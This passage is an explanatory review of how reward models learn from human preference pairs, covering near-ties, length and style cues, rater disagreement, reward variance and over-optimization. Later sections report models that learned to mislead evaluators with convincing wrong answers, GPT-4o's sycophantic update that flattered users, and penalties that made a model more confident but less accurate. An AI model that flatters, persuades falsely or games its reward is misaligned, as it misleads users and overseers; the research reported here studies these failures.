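Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their preferred method, D-optimal design, chooses the batch whose total Fisher information has the largest determinant. The determinant is close to zero if all the pairs differ in the same few features, so the method selects pairs that are close in score but varied in content. It ranked new answers more accurately than the other methods, including uncertainty sampling, with less variation between runs. This fits the calculation for near-copies, since a small predicted gap alone doesn't guarantee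 an informative label.

Neither experiment used human raters. Yang and colleagues took their labels from PairRM, an open reward model, and judged the finished policies with PairRM and GPT-4. Shen and colleagues also used open reward models as annotators. A reward model has no perception threshold, since it can compute a difference of 0.01 between two scores as reliably as a difference of 2. It may have biases, but these count as correct when the same model supplies the labels and judges the result. The experiments therefore support the theory without testing its main weakness, the noise in human judgments of close pairs.

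Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every label as equally costly, although some pairs are harder for people to judge. But the pairs they selected may not have been especially hard. A small predicted gap means that the policy gave the two answers similar scores, and those scores predicted PairRM's labels poorly, agreeing with them on about 55% of the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps and on only 61% to 63% of those with the largest. Many of the selected pairs may have differed in quality in ways that a person would have seen at once but the policy had not yet learned to recognise.

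## What a reward model learns from comparisons raters could not resolve

Those experiments used labels from reward models. When human raters cannot resolve a comparison, their label may come from chance, a surface cue or their own taste, and each affects the reward model differently.

### Chance

When a pair of equally good answers has many preference labels, random variation does little harm, because the votes split about evenly and an ideal learner scores the answers equally.

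When a pair has only one label, its own loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead, to 0.31 at a 1-point lead and 0.007 at 5 points. Training on that pair therefore keeps pushing the scores apart instead of holding them equal. A model with few adjustable weights can't fit every random label at once, so the labels mostly cancel out. A network with billions of weights may be able to memorise individual labels, for example by raising the score of an odd phrase that happened to appear in the winning answer. That phrase then also raises the score of other answers that contain it.

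Reward models can memorise their training comparisons in practice. InstructGPT's developers found that a single pass over shuffled comparisons overfit the reward model, because the same answer appeared in several pairs. They avoided this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained reward models on 15 million pairs of forum answers, ranked by users' votes, and used each pair only once. On smaller datasets, they made at least two passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Memorising an arbitrary choice doesn't help predict the choice on a new pair, so selecting a version this way limits the harm from memorisation, but it doesn't measure how much the chosen version has memorised.

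### A surface cue

The closer two answers are in quality, the more the label depends on any cue that sways most raters in the same direction. The effect of such a cue doesn't average out over many comparisons, as random variation in raters' choices does.

Suppose a rater picks answer A with probability σ(quality gap + cue). The cue is length, which adds 0.5 to the apparent quality of the longer answer, and the longer answer is equally likely to be the better or the worse one.

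At a quality gap of 2, the better answer wins 92% of the time when it is also longer and 82% of the time when it is shorter, so quality alone predicts 87% of the labels on average. The longer answer wins 92% of the time when it is better but only 18% when it is worse, so length alone predicts 55%.

At a gap of 0.2, the longer answer wins 67% of the time when it is better and 57% when it is worse. On average, the longer answer wins 62% of the time and the better answer wins 55%.

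| Quality gap | Labels that quality predicts | Labels that length predicts | Loss using quality alone | Loss using length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 55% | 0.385 | 0.687 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 62% | 0.689 | 0.663 |

The raters' length bias is worth half a point in both rows, but length has become a better predictor than quality. This happens when the quality gap between the outputs falls below 0.5 points, the size of the bias.

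The last two columns show how much training can reduce a reward model's loss from 0.693, the loss of a model that has learned nothing. On the clear pairs, learning about quality reduces the loss by almost half, while learning about length reduces it by almost nothing. On the close pairs neither helps much, but length reduces the loss about seven times as much as quality does.

With unlimited labels, a reward model that can detect both quality and length learns the same scoring rule from either set of pairs, which is quality plus half a point for being the longer answer. Nothing in the loss separates the two features, because both influence raters. The half point never changes the order of two answers that are 2 points apart in quality. When they are only 0.2 points apart, it always decides the order, so the reward model picks the longer answer every time and the better answer half the time.

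A single rater picks the better answer 55% of the time, slightly more often than the average of many raters does. Averaging removes the noise that sometimes let the better answer win, but leaves the bias.

The example is artificial. A real dataset also contains clear pairs, from which the model learns about quality. But length is easier for a network to compute than the soundness of an argument, so with limited data the model may learn to use length first. Longer answers are also often more complete, so a reward model can predict raters' choices better by favouring length, even if raters pay no attention to it.

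There is good evidence that reward models learn cues such as length first. Early in training, the reward models of Wang and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the held-out votes in which the longer answer won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one won. Their predictions also followed length more closely than the votes did. With more training, accuracy on votes for the shorter answer rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on votes for the longer answer stayed about the same. Larger models relied less on length and formatting.

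More data can partly correct an early reliance on length. This presumably requires pairs in which the shorter answer wins for a reason the network can learn. Near-ties offer few such pairs, because chance plays a large part in which answer wins.

### Differences in taste

Raters may also disagree because they have clear but opposing preferences. Suppose that 70% of raters favour a brief answer by 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale and the other 30% favour a detailed one by 2 points. The brief answer then wins about 65% of the labels, and the reward model scores it 0.63 points higher than the detailed one. No rater has a preference that mild, but the score would be the same if every rater favoured the brief answer by 0.63 points.

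Developers who collect several labels per pair often keep only the majority choice, which hides more of the disagreement. With three raters drawn from this population, the brief answer wins the vote 72% of the time, and the learned difference grows to 0.95.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that kept each rater's labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters, who scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers called a pair diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

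Three of the researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes. One pair could have several:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

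Raters also disagreed about refusals, mainly in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences and that treating it as noise is a mistake.

That is convincing for the pairs they read, although assigning causes involves judgment and they agreed with one another only moderately. It is weaker evidence about near-ties, because the researchers had set aside the pairs that every rater marked as a tie or a slight preference. Chance and surface cues should matter most in those pairs.

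The table also complicates the example of length as a cue. Earlier work found that raters as a group tend to prefer longer answers, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. The same dataset can therefore contain both a shared bias towards longer answers and personal differences in taste.

Next, Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score pairs with different levels of rater agreement. For each pair, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the probability that a rater would prefer the answer the reward model scored higher. A probability of 0.5 means the reward model gave both answers the same score.

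| Reward model | No rater opposed the majority's choice | Most raters called it a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MultiPref, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on MultiPref, every label | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Trained on HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on HelpSteer2, every label | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Skywork 27B, tested on MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |

On pairs that most raters called ties, the reward models still scored one answer higher. The 0.66 in the top row corresponds to a score difference of about 0.7. Some excess over 0.5 is unavoidable, because the calculation always takes the higher-scored answer and so counts any small error in the scores as a preference. Skywork's 0.76 looks too large to explain that way. The results don't show what produced the preference, which could be a superficial cue, memorised noise or a real difference that raters missed.

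The researchers also report that reward models are about as decisive when raters disagree as when they agree. Results from one of their models support this less strongly. That model predicted helpfulness scores on a 1-to-5 scale, and the average difference between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when raters agreed on a preference, 1.22 when their preferences diverged and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The diverging pairs therefore fall about halfway between the other two groups.

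A single reward score can't represent disagreement between raters, but a reward model could output more than one number. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, using every rater's label, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. Two answers with equal means are tied if their variances are small, but large variances suggest that people want different things.

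The team measured how well each type of model could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random pair of this kind as more divisive than a random other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models that the team trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The model with variances reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary models. A related model that predicted the whole distribution of helpfulness scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

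The scores are modest, but they show that individual labels contain usable information that the majority vote discards. The method needs several raters per pair, at least for the training set, and it can't reveal an error that every rater missed.

### How strongly reward models follow cues

Simple features predict human choices to some extent, and reward models show some tendency to favour those features even when they add nothing. This partly supports the idea that labels on close pairs mainly reflect surface cues.

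Length is the easiest cue to check. On the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick's team used, picking the longer answer improves on chance accuracy by more than half as much as the best judge does. But the longer answers may also have been better, so this doesn't establish that users chose them for their length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, to separate length and style from content. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions, rather than using the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

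The tested reward models and language-model judges favoured the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. Their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For the reward models, the conflict rate exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness and was lowest, about 15%, on list formatting.

Part of that conflict is probably noise in the human votes. If 60% of people prefer one version, a majority of three will favour the other 35% of the time, so even a reward model that always picked the more popular version would often disagree with the vote. But noise can't explain the direction of the errors. People mildly disliked the exaggerated features, which had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

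The team then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the collection on which all four reward models had trained. When only one answer used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a small imbalance compared with the reward models' strong preference for it, which suggests that training can magnify a weak cue. But the collection combines several datasets, including one with pairs that researchers constructed to include deliberate flaws, so the result doesn't show that the preference for jargon came from raters who were unable to decide.

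This result also raises a difficulty for the idea that labels on close pairs mainly record cues. The two versions in each pair had nearly the same content, yet people didn't generally prefer the padded one. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature made it more noticeable than it would be in ordinary data. A rater who sees a plain answer beside a pompous version of it may recognise the pomposity at once, but may miss it when the answers also differ in many other ways.

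How raters work seems to matter a lot. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on preferences that have no checkable answer, using labels from trained annotators, Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4. They then added separate terms for length, lists, headings and bold text to the prediction. If these terms improve the prediction, the labels depend on style in a way that the reward models' scores don't capture.

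Adding them hardly changed the results for the trained annotators, who had followed written guidelines, with several people checking each example. It substantially changed the results for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and the effect grew as the reward models became larger, were trained on more data and relied less on style. Labels from casual users seem to contain more style preference than labels from a controlled process.

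Style explains only part of the results in that experiment. More training data steadily improved the reward models' ability to spot flawed answers, but not their predictions of these subjective preferences. After the correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on the two sets of human labels, but extra training data still didn't help. The researchers suspect that forum voters and other raters also differ in what they value beyond style.

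### Quality without errors

Another way to check whether reward models rely on cues is to remove the obvious differences between texts and see what the models can still judge. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for creative writing, with 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese. They discarded texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and tried to avoid large differences in length. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for originality, style and engagement.

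Four standard reward models, which give each answer a single score, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, averaging about 65% across both languages. The paper's summary gives their accuracy as 81.8%, which is the best model's score in English.

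Ying and colleagues conclude that RLHF mostly teaches reward models to detect errors. The low scores fit that conclusion, but there are reasons for caution. One of the four single-score models was designed for mathematics, and its English results match another model's in seven of the eight genres, possibly because of a copying mistake.

The length control was also loose. Chosen English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A reward model that simply preferred longer text should have had some advantage on these pairs, but most of the models did little better than chance.

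These pairs aren't near-ties, because at least two of three annotators had to favour the same text by at least one point on the four-point scale. The average English scores were 2.9 and 1.6. The test shows that reward models can miss differences in style that trained readers see clearly, but not what the models learn when readers can't see a difference.

### Evidence that cues matter less

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) examines the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has about 160,000 training pairs. Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The two groups were about equally similar in meaning to the prompt and about equally likely to contain polite phrases or a refusal. Oprea and Bâra conclude that neither length nor similarity to the prompt can separate chosen from rejected answers on its own.

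This is good evidence against a strong, uniform preference for length in that dataset, but the preference could still depend on the pair. If raters reward extra length in explanations and penalize it in refusals, the averages could come out nearly equal. Oprea and Bâra also found that giving the reward model the answer's length as a separate input raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%, so length carried some information in combination with the text. The data come from Anthropic's early assistants of 2022, whose answers often differed in more than style.

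Another objection is that raters do respond to format and tone but are not wrong to do so. Someone following a recipe may be better off with numbered steps, and someone who has just lost a job may need a kind answer as well as an accurate one. If the numbered steps make the recipe easier to follow, they are part of the answer's quality rather than a surface cue, and the reward model should learn to favor them.

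The results for list formatting support this argument. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models strongly favoured lists, and people favoured them at about the same rate, even when the two answers had nearly identical content. The preference for flattery is harder to defend, because people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

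A preference label records only which output the rater chose, so it can't show whether a feature is a cue or part of quality. Measuring outcomes could help. The numbered format is useful if people make fewer mistakes when cooking from the numbered recipe. Confidence in a medical answer is a cue if people trust the answer more but it is wrong just as often. Whether a feature improves quality may also depend on the task. Headings that help in a manual can spoil a letter of condolence, so a reward model that learns a general bonus for headings will overrate a letter that has them.

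### What would test the claim directly

If the worked example is right, length should predict labels better as the quality gap shrinks. Testing this requires grouping pairs by quality gap and measuring how well a cue such as length predicts labels in each group. None of the studies of length, format and flattery described here did this, so they show that cues influence labels and reward models, but not that near-ties are the reason.

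Two other studies came closer. Zhang and colleagues grouped pairs by rater agreement, which is related to the quality gap, and found that reward models score one response above the other even when raters agreed on a tie. They didn't measure whether those scores depended on length or format. Frick's team found that choosing the longer answer worked slightly better when the two responses were similar. This is the predicted direction, but similar responses may still differ in quality.

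If the cue's accuracy rose from 55% to 62%, as in the example, the test could reliably detect the increase with about 800 pairs in each group. MultiPref already has 10,000 pairs with graded preferences.

Measuring the quality gap between two answers is harder. Raters' own grades aren't suitable, because a cue that changes which answer a rater picks can also change how strongly the rater prefers it. In the example, an answer that is 0.2 better but shorter looks 0.3 worse, and one that is 0.2 better and longer looks 0.7 better. Sorting pairs by how close they look would therefore put more of the pairs where the better answer is shorter in the close group, and more of those where it is longer in the clear group. A fair test needs a separate estimate of quality, perhaps from experts with enough time to check each answer.

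### Correcting one cue can strengthen another

Developers who find that a reward model favours longer outputs can subtract a length penalty from its scores. In the example, this would work perfectly if length were the only cue and the penalty were exactly half a point.

Suppose that confident phrasing also adds 0.25 to an answer's apparent quality, independently of its length and actual quality. When the quality gap is 0.2, length determines every comparison, because its effect of 0.5 exceeds the combined 0.45 from confidence and quality. Once the penalty cancels the effect of length, confidence determines every comparison, because 0.25 exceeds 0.2. The reward model therefore picks the better answer half the time both before and after the correction.

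*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader form of this problem. Reward bias substitution occurs when a correction reduces a reward's reliance on one feature, and training then pushes the policy towards another without improving true quality. The features need to be correlated, so that changing one tends to change the others. For example, a length penalty also discourages hedges such as "this may depend on", because they add words.

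To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

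The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident while getting many more trivia questions wrong. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, and its tendency to abandon an answer when the user objected didn't change by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

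Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to pressure shifting from length to confidence. The rise in stated confidence is small next to the 15-point fall in accuracy, and shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the right answer. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have considered the correction a success.

A length penalty could also favour agreement with the user. The same researchers examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a personal dispute and whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not clearly have this effect.

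Ordinary reward-model tests can't detect the substitution. They score a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training writes new ones, and how length, confidence and accuracy correlate in those answers depends on the policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting policies for the same reward model, correction and test set. Any score computed on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of each answer. After training, one policy improved cleanly, one improved but picked up another bias, one swapped one bias for another with no gain in quality, and one got worse because the correction went too far.

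The proof shows that such cases can exist, not that they are common. But the researchers also retested a published length correction on five reward models and found a similar mismatch. Over a whole set of answers, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. Training depends on comparisons within a prompt, because the policy chooses between possible answers to the same question.

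They propose training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, then measuring true quality and several other features of the output, including confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported enough of this evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of shifting it to another feature. The check covers only features that someone thought to measure, and true quality is hard to measure for answers that raters couldn't tell apart.

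## What a policy does with a reward that cannot rank its best answers

Common forms of reinforcement learning for language models make an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the policy's answers to the same prompt, and less likely if it scores below. Once most of the policy's answers are good, further improvement depends on how the reward model scores good answers relative to one another.

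Suppose a policy writes short and long answers to a prompt equally often, and the short ones are 0.2 better on the Bradley-Terry scale. With β at 0.1, the policy that maximises the training objective depends on the scores as follows:

| Reward model's score for the short answers | Share of short answers after training | Change in average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 higher (correct) | 88% | +0.08 |
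| Equal to the long answers | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 lower, because length adds 0.5 | 5% | −0.09 |

The policy misses a possible improvement when its answers get equal scores, but the length bonus makes it worse by slightly more than correct scores would have improved it.

### A flat reward slows training

The spread of the scores determines how fast a policy can learn from them. Reward variance measures this spread for one policy and one prompt:

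reward variance = average of (score − mean score)² over the policy's answers

The reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. It is 0.01 if the two kinds of answer above have scores 0.2 apart, and 1 if their scores are 2 apart.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance makes training slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V to a hundredth makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples.

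An accurate reward model can still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. The model could rank every pair correctly while giving all the policy's likely answers almost the same score.

To test this, the researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the scores of an existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five imperfect reward models on different mixtures of pairs. They also made a flat version of the true reward by squeezing its scores together without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured the following on the starting policy's own answers:

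| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on pairs from the starting policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on no such pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on the imperfect models, and sometimes fell.

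This is good evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in training. It doesn't show that developers should maximize variance, because random errors and surface cues also spread scores out. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise more than with the others.

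When two answers are nearly tied, whether a flat reward does harm depends on why the raters couldn't choose between them. If the answers are equally good, the policy has nothing to learn from the comparison, and a weak signal is correct. If one contains an error that the raters missed, the flat reward does not train the policy to avoid that error.

Making the signal stronger doesn't solve this, because it magnifies the differences that came from chance along with those that came from quality. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by ten, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, normally rescales scores for each prompt by dividing their differences by their standard deviation. A small, random spread among near-tied answers can therefore produce updates as large as those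 from a real difference in quality.

Razin and colleagues proved that two policies of equal average quality can need different reward models, because each policy writes different answers. A reward model that separated an early policy's good and bad answers well may therefore give a later policy little to learn from, if it scores all the later policy's answers almost the same.

### Errors among the best answers count most

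A reward model can be wrong about most answers without doing much harm if it is right about the best ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived this in *Chasing the Tail* from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/β).

Their Theorem 1 gives each answer a true reward between 0 and 1, spread evenly over the reference policy's answers to a prompt. An answer with a true reward of 0.9 is therefore better than 90% of what the reference policy writes. The reward model gives each answer a score *u*, also spread evenly from 0 to 1, but it may put the answers in a different order. The win rate is the chance that an answer from the trained policy is truly better than one from the reference policy:

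win rate = ∫₀¹ t(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here t(u) is the true reward of the answers that the reward model scores *u*. The formula averages true rewards with weights that grow exponentially with the score. When β is 0.02, an answer with a score of 1 has about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of an answer with a score of 0.9, and the trained policy takes more than 99% of its answers from the tenth that the reward model scores highest.

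The KL depends only on β, so a correct order can be compared with a wrong one at the same distance from the reference. For small β, the KL is close to ln(1/β) − 1.

Suppose the reward model ranks the lower 90% of answers correctly and also knows which answers belong in the top tenth. Within the top tenth, its order may be correct, random or reversed. *Chasing the Tail* considers the reversed case, and the random case follows from the same formula, because answers in the top tenth have an average true reward of 0.95 regardless of their scores:

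| β | KL | Win rate, correct order | Win rate, top tenth random | Win rate, top tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.890 |
| 0.04 | 2.2 | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.919 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.910 |

When β is 0.1, the order of the best answers hardly matters. As β falls, the policy concentrates on the answers with the highest scores. With a random order, the win rate can't rise above 0.95. With a reversed order, it peaks at about 0.925 and then falls towards 0.90, while the reward model's average score keeps rising towards 1. This is over-optimization, and the scores alone wouldn't reveal it, because the average score in each row is the same for all three orders.

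Unresolved labels therefore limit the policy's gains, and biased labels can undo some of them. Even when the reward model reverses the order of the top tenth of answers, the policy remains far better than the reference, whose win rate against itself is 0.5, because the reward model still separates those answers from the rest.

Errors lower in the ranking matter much less. If the top tenth of answers is in the correct order and the other 90% is in random order, the win rate at β = 0.02 is 0.977, only 0.003 below the best possible. Putting the top tenth in random order lowers the win rate by ten times as much.

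Ranking the best answers at random also moves the policy further than necessary. If the reward model gave every answer in the top tenth the same score of 0.95, the win rate would still be about 0.95, but the KL would fall from 2.9 to 2.2. The extra movement comes from arbitrarily favouring some of the best answers over others, which makes the policy's answers less varied without making them better.

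### What the theorem assumes

Assuming that true rewards are evenly spread does little harm when calculating win rates, because any continuous measure of quality can be converted to a rank. But a win rate counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. If the top tenth of answers are nearly tied, the fall from 0.98 to 0.95 may be a loss of quality that no user would notice. If a few answers are far better than the rest, the loss could be much larger than the win rate suggests.

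The theorem also requires the reward model's scores to be evenly spread, which excludes a reward model that gives its best answers nearly equal scores. And it requires the score to depend only on true quality, which excludes a reward model with a length bonus, because it gives equally good answers different scores when their lengths differ. The reversed order is therefore only a simplified picture of a surface cue, and an extreme one, because a real cue would usually put some of the best answers in the right order.

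The formula describes a policy that has fully maximised its objective. Developers often stop training much earlier, partly to avoid over-optimisation, so reward errors among the best answers may do less harm than the formula predicts. The theorem is a strong argument for accuracy among those answers when training goes far enough for the policy to concentrate on them. It has little bearing on short training runs, where the speed of learning may matter more.

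### Over-optimization in trained policies

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this problem while developing the company's early assistant. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and used the second to check the results. If a policy had genuinely improved, both reward models should have given it higher scores.

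The two reward models gave the policy similar scores early in training. After about 150,000 training samples, the first scored it higher than the second did. The researchers repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found a similar divergence each time. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The experiment is better at detecting noise than bias. If the first reward model has memorised chance choices in its half of the labels, the second should not share those errors, and the scores should diverge. But the same crowdworkers supplied both halves, so a preference for long or confident answers could have raised both scores together. Bai and colleagues similarly called the experiments "not conclusive" because the two reward models might fail in the same way. The gap between the scores also shows only that the first reward model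 rated the answers higher than the second did, not that the answers became worse.

At an earlier stage of the same project, the policies gave the same exaggerated response to almost any sensitive question. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers traced this to how they had collected the safety labels. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of the two, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a thoughtful reply to a difficult request. The policy reached scores near the top of the range in the safety data, where the labels gave it little guidance.

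This shows what a policy can do when the reward model has learned to recognise bad answers but not to rank good ones. The problem wasn't near-ties, since raters might have found the missing comparisons easy. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

Later in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton published what became the standard curves for over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a strong model instead of human raters to define true quality, so they could track it as a policy trained against an imperfect reward. They found over-optimization in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

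Earlier theories related the decline to the reward model's overall error, whereas in the theorem in *Chasing the Tail* it depends mostly on errors among the best answers. The paper's experiments with rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for grading an answer, support this, because rubrics refined by comparing very good answers delayed the decline. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached the same true reward while moving less from the starting policy. The best reward model may therefore depend on the length of training, since a less accurate one with a wide spread of scores can produce faster gains at first and over-optimization later.

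### When people can't see the errors

These experiments measured true quality with another model, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human evaluators and questions with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument and ten minutes to judge each program.

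After RLHF, evaluators approved the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
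| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Evaluators spent about the same time as before or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

The story experiments, however, have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the story, so they couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The policy received only the story's opening, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

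Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer Llama model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose during training. When they again left out the text missing from the original experiment but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result seems to depend on details of the setup. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, but they found that the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

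The original study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is more useful as an example of what can happen when a reward depends on how convincing an answer is and is assigned without the facts needed to check it. The study doesn't isolate near-ties. One answer to each story question was correct and the other was wrong, so the quality gap was large even when evaluators missed it. The programming reward didn't come from preference labels, and evaluators judged one output at a time.

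In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

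The thumbs ratings were one of several changes, and others affected memory and the freshness of the data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that separated the causes. Each rating applied to a single answer, so the case doesn't show what happens when people label pairs of nearly equal answers.

It does show how a reward and the tests used to check it can share a bias. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, measuring their thumbs ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. The results suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

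## Filtering, weighting and tie labels for close pairs

Developers can limit the harm from close pairs without giving up comparisons. They can drop those pairs, change how the loss treats them, let raters record a tie, or collect several labels per pair. The best choice depends on why the raters couldn't decide.

### Dropping pairs and adding margins

The simplest change gives each pair a weight *w* in the reward model's loss:

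loss = −w log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Dropping a pair is the same as giving it a weight of 0. A weight between 0 and 1 shrinks the correction, but training still pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the label. A low weight therefore limits both the harm from a chance label and what the model learns from a real difference.

A margin *m* changes how far ahead the chosen answer has to be:

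loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With a margin of 3, two equal scores give a loss of 3.05 instead of 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.69 only when the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one. For Llama 2, Meta used a large margin when annotators rated the chosen answer "significantly better" and a small one when they could hardly tell the two answers apart.

A large margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on the most distinct pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on the closest pairs went from 54.5% to 54.3%. This makes sense, because the margin reflects how strongly annotators preferred one answer but adds no evidence about which of two close answers is better.

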